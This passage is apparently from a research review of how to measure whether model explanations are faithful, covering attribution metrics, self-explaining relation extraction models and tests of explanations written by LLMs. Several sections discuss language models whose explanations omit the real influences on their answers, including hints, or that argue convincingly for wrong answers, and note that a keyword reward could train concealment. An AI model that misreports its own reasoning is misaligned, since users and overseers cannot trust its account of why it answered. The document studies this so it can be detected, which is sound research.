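A proof of rank-non-equivalence needs only one constructed case, so it doesn't show how often metrics conflict on trained models, though they sometimes do. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) used four methods to explain a convolutional network's prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME was the worst of the four by sufficiency, and leave-one-out was the best. The two swapped places when the metric was the share of words that had to be deleted, in order of importance, to change the label. Zhao and Aletras also found that their metrics ranked attribution methods differently.

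### Testing the metrics

To find out which metrics can be trusted, Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity, which Zhao and Aletras later used for soft deletion. Diagnosticity is meant to be the probability that a metric ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. In practice, they paired an explanation from LIME, leave-one-out or a gradient method with random scores.

They built 8,000 such pairs for each combination of model and dataset, using film reviews and news. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the real method won, and the average number of model runs each metric requires.

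| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Correlation between scores and probabilities as words return | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
| Correlation between scores and probabilities as words disappear | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Share of words deleted before the label changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the label | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

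The last metric's score is so low because deleting one word rarely changes the label. The real method and the random scores therefore usually get the same result, and a tie doesn't count as a win. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have the highest averages and take little computation.

The recommendation depends on attribution methods being more faithful than random scores. Chan and colleagues prove that if this is false for less than a fraction ε of the pairs, the measured diagnosticity is off by less than ε. But they assume that ε is small without measuring it. If it were 0.2, comprehensiveness's 77% could be wrong by almost 20 points, more than the gap between most of the metrics. The test is also easier than what researchers usually want a metric to do, which is to distinguish a method from a slightly better one. A metric can separate LIME from random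 scores and still fail to do that.

Zhao and Aletras reported figures below 40% for normalised versions of the same two metrics, perhaps partly because of ties. In their study, diagnosticity also varied more between datasets than between attribution methods. The tests used to evaluate the metrics are therefore unsettled too.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) replaced random scores with a more controlled contrast between two edited copies of a language model that should give the same answer for different reasons. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", one copy is edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and the other to treat her as a lawyer, so both should answer no. An explanation that mentions a researcher is faithful to the first copy but not the second, and a good metric should rate it as more faithful to the first.

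Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on two language models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, and all seven often failed to beat a random baseline. Metrics that give a graded score did better than those that give only a yes or no. All seven evaluate explanations written in sentences, so the result doesn't carry over to comprehensiveness or sufficiency. The result also depends on how the models were edited. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited a model by supplying the new fact in its prompt, and a model may not use that fact to reach its answer.

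The same design would suit relation extraction. A researcher could train one model to predict a birth relation whenever a sentence contains "zorp", and another to do so whenever it contains "blick". Both models would predict a birth relation for a sentence that contains both words. An explanation that marks "zorp" would be right only for the first model, so a metric should give it a higher score on that model. This test would not assume that existing methods are better than chance.

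### Rival accounts of faithfulness

Researchers who test metrics in this way treat faithfulness as one property that current metrics measure badly, but bad measurement does not explain all of the disagreement. There is plenty of evidence for bad measurement, including damaged inputs, ties, and scores that depend on the model's confidence. If it were the only cause, better metrics should gradually come to agree. In the {CEO} example, however, sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict even though there is no measurement error to remove. A defender could reply that the only faithful rationale is {CEO, president}, and that both metrics would favour it. That reply works for this example but not for Shanklin and colleagues' example with four inputs. Nothing about that model is uncertain, yet among the three rationales of two inputs, the best by sufficiency is not the best by comprehensiveness.

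Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Every explanation loses information by simplifying the model, so a critic can always find an input where the explanation doesn't match the model's behavior. Showing that a method is not perfectly faithful therefore achieves little. They would rather know how faithful it is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. This fits the experimental results, in which the best method varies with the model and the data. However, they leave it to others to define a scale for faithfulness, and existing scales rank the same explanations differently, so grading explanations by degree doesn't resolve the conflict.

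Shanklin and colleagues consider faithfulness incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation is for. All the metrics they rewrite measure whether an explanation accurately describes the model's behaviour, but a list of words can be read as more than one claim about that behaviour. The explanation {CEO} could mean that "CEO" is enough for the prediction or that the prediction depends on it. Someone checking an extracted fact needs only enough evidence, so sufficiency is the natural test. A developer who wants to know whether the model would still work without a certain word needs comprehensiveness.

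Their own case study shows the main difficulty with this account, which is that even detailed rules for how an explanation is used can leave the choice of metric open. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley values. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the two combined factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the combined factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. Shanklin and colleagues find that the law and the purposes of the notice support comparing the applicant with someone near the approval threshold,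 but don't settle how to treat joint effects.

The account also leaves out what happens inside the model. Because an assessment can use only outputs, any explanation would get the same score on both of Hao's networks. Someone who thinks an explanation should describe the computation would say these metrics test something else. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that this view is possible.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that disagreement between attribution methods is mathematically unavoidable. They base this on a result by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), which they summarise as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

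The two job titles show how such a limit can arise, although this example is not Bilodeau and colleagues' proof. Suppose one model gives the relation a probability of 0.95 if either title is present and 0.05 otherwise, while another gives 0.95 only if both are present and 0.05 otherwise. If a method's scores must sum to the two words' total effect of 0.90, and words with interchangeable roles must get equal scores, then each title gets 0.45 in both models. But deleting "CEO" leaves the first model at 0.95 and drops the second to 0.05, so a user can't tell from the scores what the deletion would do.

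This limit disappears if the user gives up one of the requirements. Leave-one-out scores don't have to sum to the total effect, and they distinguish the two models, with 0 for "CEO" in one and 0.90 in the other. A researcher with a definite question can often answer it by running the model on the relevant case. An impossibility result also doesn't explain all of the disagreement that researchers have measured. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are supposed to approximate the same quantity, so their near-zero correlation on DistilBERT can't come from different requirements alone. At least one must be approximating it badly, or the two must be using different reference inputs.

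## Explanations produced by the model itself

Post-hoc methods often disagree about what a model relied on, so some researchers have the model produce its own explanation. A selector model marks words in the sentence and predicts the relation from them. A large language model can write a justification for its label. In both cases the explanation comes from the same system as the prediction, but this does not guarantee that the explanation is faithful.

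### A word tagger for TACRED

Tang and Surdeanu's self-explaining model consists of one encoder, SpanBERT, and three small classifiers. SpanBERT reads the entity-masked sentence and produces a vector for each token. One classifier uses the vector of the special token at the start to decide whether the sentence states any relation. The second, a tagger, marks each word as important or unimportant. The third names the relation from three averages, joined end to end:

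[ mean vector of the marked words ; mean vector of the subject ; mean vector of the object ]

This relation classifier never receives the vectors of unmarked words.

The tagger learns from examples of important words, but the rules match only 20.7% of the training sentences that have a relation, so training starts with those sentences alone and adds the rest later. For a sentence without a matching rule, the tagger learns from its own best prediction. It marks every word it scores above 0.8, leaves out every word below 0.2, and tries both options for words in between.

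In the paper's example, "SUBJ-PER was born in OBJ-CITY", the tagger gives "born" a score of 0.86 and "in" a score of 0.25, so the candidates are "born" and "born in". If the relation classifier gives *per:city_of_birth* a probability of 0.8 with "born" and 0.5 with "born in", the tagger trains on "born" as though a person had marked it. The number of candidates averaged 85 in the first pass through the full data and 22 ten passes later. Each training step took about six times as long as for a plain SpanBERT, but prediction took no longer.

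Producing explanations did not reduce the model's accuracy. Its F1 on TACRED's relations was 70.5, compared with 70.1 for the plain SpanBERT, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Without the tagger, its F1 was 70.6. On CoNLL04, the full model scored 79.5 and the plain model 75.8, though the plain model's scores varied by nearly 5 points between runs.

Tang and Surdeanu did not test faithfulness, because they consider a relation classifier faithful by design if it relies only on the marked words and the entities.

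### Unmarked words can still matter

The argument is incomplete because SpanBERT encodes the whole sentence before the tagger selects any words. The vector for "born" that the relation classifier receives therefore also contains information from the surrounding words. Discarding an unmarked word's vector does not remove that word's influence on the other vectors.

One of the model's errors in the paper shows how a prediction can depend on a word that the explanation leaves out. A TACRED sentence says that Benjamin Chertoff "was not a close relative of Michael Chertoff". The model wrongly predicted *per:other_family*, and the tagger marked no words. The relation classifier had only the vectors of two masked people, who could just as well have been spouses or siblings. The prediction may have been a guess, but more likely the encoder had already mixed "relative" into the entity vectors. Explanations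 with no context words made up about 4% of a TACRED sample and 19% of a CoNLL04 sample.

The explanation also doesn't cover the model's first decision, whether there is a relation. The classifier that makes this decision uses the start token, whose vector summarises the entire sentence. Four fifths of TACRED's examples are labelled *no_relation*, so this is the only decision that matters for most of them. Removing the classifier lowered F1 by 3 points.

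The same objection applies to any model that encodes first and selects afterwards. If S is the set of marked positions, such a model computes

prediction = g( h(i) for i in S ), where h(i) = encoder(x(1), …, x(n)) at position i

The design guarantees that vectors outside S have no effect on the prediction, but words outside S can still affect it because each h(i) depends on every word. In the extreme case, the encoder could put all the information needed for the prediction into the vector of the final full stop, and the tagger could mark only that full stop. The classifier would then use only the marked token's vector, but the explanation would be worthless because it would not show which words led to the prediction.

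How far Tang and Surdeanu's model departs from its explanations is unknown, but another of their experiments provides some evidence. They turned the explanations into rules, each of which assigns a relation when the marked words appear with the same grammatical links to the two entities. Words outside those links have no effect on a rule's output. When they applied the rules from the training sentences to the test set, 49% of the relations the rules assigned were correct, compared with 72% for the neural model. The neural model therefore seems to use information that the marked words and their grammatical links don't contain. This evidence is weak because wrong labels in the training data could also have produced many of the bad rules.

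Combined with the hand-written rules, rules made from the model's predictions on the test sentences had an F1 of 68.3, close to the neural model's. This score is less impressive than it looks because each new rule was then used to classify the sentence it came from.

A simple, direct check of faithfulness would be to replace the unmarked words in a sentence and run the encoder again, keeping the original set of marked positions. If replacing "relative" with "colleague" in the Chertoff sentence changed the prediction, the empty explanation would be unfaithful.

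### Selecting words before encoding them

Selector models may avoid this problem by using two networks with separate encoders. The first network reads the sentence and selects words, and the second reads only the selected words. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola used this design in 2016. An unselected word can then affect the second network only by influencing which words the first one selects.

Tang and Surdeanu tried two encoders when they adapted that model to TACRED, and report that a single shared encoder performed better, though they don't say by how much. There is good reason to expect two encoders to do worse, because the second network receives only the words the selector passes on. For example, the sentence about Ed's birth in 1561 also names his parents, John and Mary. If the selector passes on only "born" and the two entities, the second network can't determine whether the date belongs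 to Ed or John. It needs more of the sentence to get the relation right, which makes the explanation longer. A shared encoder processes the whole sentence before any words are discarded, so it can determine who was born.

Even with separate encoders, selecting words before encoding them guarantees only that they are enough for the second network's prediction. It doesn't show why the selector chose them or whether each one matters. The selector processes the full sentence, so its choice of words can encode the relation it detects. It might select "in" for births and "the" for deaths, and the second network could learn this code because the two train together. The second network may also ignore some of the words it receives, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' experiments with planted articles.

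### Selectors that learn without rules

The version of this model without rules, which shares the encoder with the classifier, nearly matched the full model's relation accuracy but scored only 8.3 against the words people chose. Its precision and recall imply that it marked about 15 words for every word people marked, which is most of a typical TACRED sentence. Tang and Surdeanu had tuned it for relation accuracy, which they say made its explanations worse.

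Relation accuracy stayed about the same whether the model marked a few words, marked nearly all of them, or had no tagger. This could be because the choice of vectors makes little difference once the encoder has read the whole input, or because a few words are enough to identify most TACRED relations and the extra vectors do no harm. In either case, training for accuracy alone would do little to limit how many words the tagger marks.

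Hu and colleagues therefore impose a length limit in RE2, the model whose rationales they showed to human readers. Each token gets an importance score s(i), computed by comparing its vector with those of the two entities. The model then looks for the selection with the highest total of

Σ m(i) s(i) + Σ m(i) m(i+1) r(i)

where m(i) is 1 if the model keeps token i and 0 if not. The second sum gives a bonus r(i) whenever two neighbouring tokens are both kept. The selection may contain at most 60% of the tokens. Finding the best one exactly is hard, so the model approximates it by sampling.

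Suppose the sentence is "SUBJ-PER was born in OBJ-CITY on Monday", and the model may keep two context words. With invented scores of 0.9 for "born", 0.6 for "Monday" and 0.3 for "in", and a bonus of 0.5 for adjacent words, "born in" totals 1.7 and "born" with "Monday" totals 1.5. Without the bonus, the model would keep "Monday" instead of "in". The bonus makes the rationale easier to read, but also less faithful if "Monday" influenced the model more than "in" did.

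RE2 raised F1 on TACRED from 73.3 to 74.2, while three other rationale selection methods raised it to between 73.5 and 73.8. Its rationales were also much more fluent than those of the other methods. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 5.7, compared with over 12 for the other methods and 4.0 for complete sentences. People rated the rationales 4.0 out of 5 for how much of the necessary information they contained, compared with 4.3 for complete sentences.

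These results support RE2 as a way of shortening sentences for readers. They don't show that its predictions depend only on the words it keeps, because the model applies its selection to vectors that BERT has already computed from the whole sentence.

### CogRE and its keyword reward

A model can also write an explanation instead of selecting one. An early example on TACRED is *Interpretability Rules* (Tang and Surdeanu, 2021), which trained a relation classifier together with a decoder that generates explanations, using rules as the only supervision. The generated text scored over 90% on BLEU, which measures the word sequences it shares with a reference. Joint training doesn't by itself make the classifier use the decoder's output, so the high score mostly shows that the decoder learned to generate text resembling the rules.

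Large language models can justify a label without any rules. In *Peeking inside the Black-Box*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a method called CogRE to train such models to extract relations and explain them. They used one-shot relation extraction, in which the model gets one example sentence for each relation and no relation names. For each example, the model answers yes or no to whether a new sentence expresses the same relation. If every answer is no, the prediction is *no_relation*.

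CogRE prompts the model to summarise each sentence as a short statement, pick out keywords that express the relation, explain whether the two relations match, and then answer. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase a numerical reward, improves the process further. A correct "yes" earns 3 points and a correct "no" earns 1, with matching penalties for wrong answers.

A second reward is for the explanation. Guo and colleagues collected explanations that the untrained model had written for correct matches and had GPT-4o extract typical keywords for each relation, about ten per relation. The dictionary also includes words from the relation's name. The explanation's score for a relation is

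(0.4 × entity keywords found + 1.0 × relation keywords found) / (number of words / 5)

and the reward is the average for the true relations of the two sentences. An explanation of 50 words with two entity keywords and three relation keywords scores 3.8 / 10 = 0.38. The same keywords in 25 words would score 0.76, so the reward also favours brevity. The model receives it only if its answer is correct.

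Human raters gave each explanation one point for each of the two sentences it summarized correctly and concisely, and one point for a reasonable comparison of the two relations. They rated 40 explanations per setting, half of which were for wrong answers. The table gives F1 and the total rating out of 120 for two models with about 14 billion parameters each. NYT29 is a dataset of relations in news text.

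| Model and dataset | F1: no training | F1: accuracy reward | F1: both rewards | Rating: no training | Rating: accuracy reward | Rating: both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, TACRED | 31.1 | 34.4 | 37.3 | 89 | 93 | 111 |
| Qwen2.5, TACRED | 28.8 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 85 | 87 | 104 |
| Phi-4, NYT29 | 17.3 | 41.0 | 45.0 | 69 | 87 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5, NYT29 | 24.7 | 27.7 | 48.1 | 59 | 58 | 91 |

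These F1 scores are not comparable with the scores of about 70 that models reach after training on labelled examples of every TACRED relation. An earlier system that combines rules with a neural network scored 24.5 on TACRED in the one-shot setting.

It is unclear whether the keyword reward improves accuracy on TACRED, because the test sample has only 82 pairs with a matching relation. Phi-4 found 50 of them with the keyword reward and 39 without it, while Qwen2.5's F1 hardly changed. Qwen2.5 gained much more on NYT29, where the sample has 704 matching pairs. Phi-4's F1 of 41.0 on NYT29 looks like a mistake, since the reported precision and recall imply about 27.

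The ratings improved more consistently. The keyword reward raised them in all four settings, by 12 to 33 points over the accuracy reward alone. After training, Phi-4 wrote "enroll" or "attend" when explaining *per:schools_attended*, where it had previously used vague words such as "associated".

### What keyword agreement measures

Agreement with a keyword dictionary measures plausibility. The dictionary depends on the true relation, so an explanation would get the same score however the model had reached its answer. When the model that has memorised Irene Morgan Kirkaldy's birthplace is given the sentence that states it, an explanation that mentions "born" gets the keyword reward, and one that says the model relied on her name gets less. The reward would then train the model to leave its real reason out of its explanations.

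The human ratings don't measure faithfulness either, since raters judged only whether the summaries and the comparison made sense. They rated explanations of wrong answers almost as highly as explanations of right ones. For Phi-4 on TACRED with both rewards, ten explanations of wrongly accepted pairs received 29 of 30 points. The summaries account for at most 20 points, so at least nine of the ten comparisons must have seemed reasonable. Unless the labels were wrong, the trained model gave convincing arguments for wrong answers.

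The model writes the steps before its answer, so they can influence it, and there is some evidence that they do. Without training, Phi-4's F1 on TACRED fell from 31.1 to 24.6 when Guo and colleagues removed the keyword step, and to 9.8 when they removed the reasoning step. These drops show that writing the steps helps on average, but a particular keyword may still have no effect on a particular answer, because the model may benefit from restating the sentence in its own words. A researcher could test this by changing the keywords before the model answers and checking whether the answer changes.

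Training can also weaken this link. After the keyword reward shortened Qwen2.5's responses on NYT29, the model sometimes skipped the reasoning after its summaries.

### Inserting a word and checking whether the explanation mentions it

Researchers have developed tests for written explanations on other classification tasks. One widely used test inserts a word into the input. If the model's answer changes, the word influenced the decision, so a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it.

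Suppose a relation extraction model predicts *per:city_of_birth* for "SUBJ-PER was born in OBJ-CITY" but *no_relation* for "SUBJ-PER was reportedly born in OBJ-CITY". An explanation of the second prediction that doesn't mention "reportedly" fails the test. Both inputs are normal sentences, so the test avoids the main problem with deleting words.

Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, used this test on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were inference between sentences and two kinds of commonsense question. GPT-4o inserted adjectives and adverbs, 20 for each text. When an insertion changed the answer, the explanation omitted the inserted word 54.8% of the time.

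Each model then revised its explanation three times. When the model criticised its own explanation in prose, the failure rate fell to 47.6%. When the revision prompt listed the five most important input words, the rate fell to 36.0% with words chosen by attention weights, 36.3% with words chosen by integrated gradients, and 37.2% with words named by the model itself.

The improvement on this test is real, but an explanation is more likely to pass if it mentions more of the input, and a model that copied the entire sentence would never fail. Explanations became longer with each revision, and longer ones failed less often. Length can't be the whole reason, because criticism in prose produced the longest explanations and helped least. However, a list of five words from a short text has a fair chance of including the inserted one, even if the words are chosen at random. The main results don't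 include a list of five random words for comparison, which would show how much the choice of words matters.

### Training models to mention what influenced them

A fairer score also penalises mentioning words that had no influence. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, measure the correlation between two yes-or-no facts about each insertion: whether it changed the answer, and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose 50 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the explanations mention 40 of those and 10 of the others. The correlation is

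(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.60

The failure rate would be 10/50 = 20% by Wang and Atanasova's measure. A model that mentioned every insertion would have a perfect failure rate of 0%, but it would score zero on Cheah and colleagues' measure.

They turned this idea into a training reward. The model earns a point if it mentions an insertion that influenced its answer or leaves out one that had no influence, and nothing otherwise. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on inference and social commonsense questions. The insertions were either single words or hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

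Before training, the correlations were near zero. After training, they rose to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen on single words. For hints, the paper reports 0.66 and 0.61, but it gives the same two figures for a different experiment, so one of the pairs may be a copying error. The trained models also did well on datasets they had not trained on, with correlations of up to 0.69.

The explanations themselves needed training because being able to identify an influence evidently doesn't lead a model to report it. In the other experiment, the team first trained the models only to say, yes or no, whether an insertion had changed their answer. For single-word insertions, their predictions correlated with the truth at 0.54 and 0.55. Yet when these models explained their answers, they still didn't mention the words that had influenced them.

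It is less clear what the trained models learned. They may have gained some access to their own reasons, or they may have learned which kinds of inserted word usually change an answer. For example, "secretly" alters the likely motive in a story about staying late at work, and an outside observer could guess that it matters. A general habit of reporting influences should carry over from single words to hints, but there was little transfer. Llama reached 0.18 in that direction and showed no transfer in reverse, while Qwen showed none from words to hints. To test whether a model learned only which kinds of word matter, one could train a second model to predict which insertions change the first model's answers. If the second model did equally well, the first model's reports would not require special knowledge of itself.

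Cheah and colleagues also point out that they identified influential insertions using the original model's answers, but training changes how the model answers. The scores could therefore rise partly because the model's decisions shift towards the original record of influential insertions, rather than because its explanations improve.

### Deleting the cited words

If an explanation quotes the input or names important words, a researcher can delete those words and see whether the answer changes, as with any other rationale. This test has the usual problems of deletion, and a written explanation may also paraphrase the input, using words that don't appear there and so can't be deleted. For example, CogRE rewards the model for writing the keyword "attend" even if the sentence says "a graduate of".

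*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) compares two measures of faithfulness. The first averages three scores, one of which comes from a version of this test. The model names the important keywords in a text, the researchers remove them, and the model should recognise that the remaining text is insufficient. The other two scores check whether questions about the explanation can be answered from it and whether the prediction changes when the explanation is rewritten to support another label. The second measure uses only a rewriting test. The researchers rewrite the explanation to support a different answer, show it to the model in a new session, and count the original as faithful if the model switches answers.

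Neither test measures the original decision very directly. Almost any reader would notice that "SUBJ-PER was ___ OBJ-CITY" lacks information, whether or not the missing words had determined their earlier answer. The rewriting test shows that a model will follow an explanation it is given, which may reflect how easily its answer can be changed more than how it first chose that answer.

The two measures conflicted on about half of the explanations across six reasoning datasets and four models. Dhaini and colleagues counted only the top quarter of explanations as faithful by the first measure, so some conflict was unavoidable. But if half of them counted as faithful by the second measure and the two measures were unrelated, they would also conflict half of the time. Their agreement may therefore be no better than chance.

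Quoted evidence is easier to check than an explanation in prose. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro label texts and quote the evidence for their labels. On the three datasets with shorter texts, the models failed to return a valid quotation less than 5% of the time, but on long articles about clinical trials, GPT-4 failed 40% of the time.

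On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 63% when the evidence that people had marked was removed, and rose to 91% when the model saw only that evidence. This confirms that GPT-4's accuracy depends on the marked sentences. It doesn't test GPT-4's explanations, because the experiment removed the sentences people chose rather than the ones the model quoted.

Elbakian and Carton test what they call external faithfulness, which is whether a wrong quotation is a sign of a wrong label. They don't claim that the quotations are faithful. On SciFact, GPT-4's quotations had an F1 of 0.76 against the human evidence when its label was right and 0.11 when it was wrong. The size of this gap may be misleading, because SciFact has a label for claims that the text doesn't address. Those claims have no evidence to quote, so any quotation counts as wrong, much as any marked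 word would for *no_relation*. On MultiRC, which has no such label, the gap was only 0.71 to 0.59 for GPT-4, and Gemini showed none.

### Comparing written explanations with attributions

A written explanation can also be compared with attribution scores for the same prediction. If "born" has the highest score but the explanation mentions only "Baltimore", at least one of them is wrong. The comparison needs no human annotation and no change to the input, but it can't show which is wrong. Attribution methods barely agree on transformers, so the result could depend on the method chosen.

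Wang and Atanasova's results give some indirect support for such comparisons. Explanations that took account of the words ranked as important by attention or integrated gradients more often mentioned the insertion that had changed the answer. The attributions therefore seem to contain some correct information about which words influenced the answer. But words that the model itself named worked almost as well, so the attribution methods added little for this purpose.

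### Applying these tests to relation extraction

The insertion, deletion and rewriting tests of written explanations described here were all done on tasks other than relation extraction. For relation extraction, the selector models and CogRE were evaluated on accuracy, agreement with references and human ratings, none of which measures faithfulness.

The insertion test would be easy to use with CogRE. A researcher could insert words into the new sentence, find those that change the answer, and check whether the explanation mentions them. CogRE's brevity reward might lower its score on this test, since a short explanation has less room to mention an inserted word that changed the answer.

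Testing for reliance on entity names requires a different edit. If a language model predicts a birthplace relation for the sentence about Kirkaldy changing trains, but *no_relation* when an invented name replaces hers, the name influenced the first answer. Searching the explanation for her name would not show whether it discloses this influence, because an explanation of a relation between two entities nearly always names both. Someone has to read the explanation and judge whether it attributes the prediction to prior knowledge of Kirkaldy or to a statement in the sentence about where she was born.
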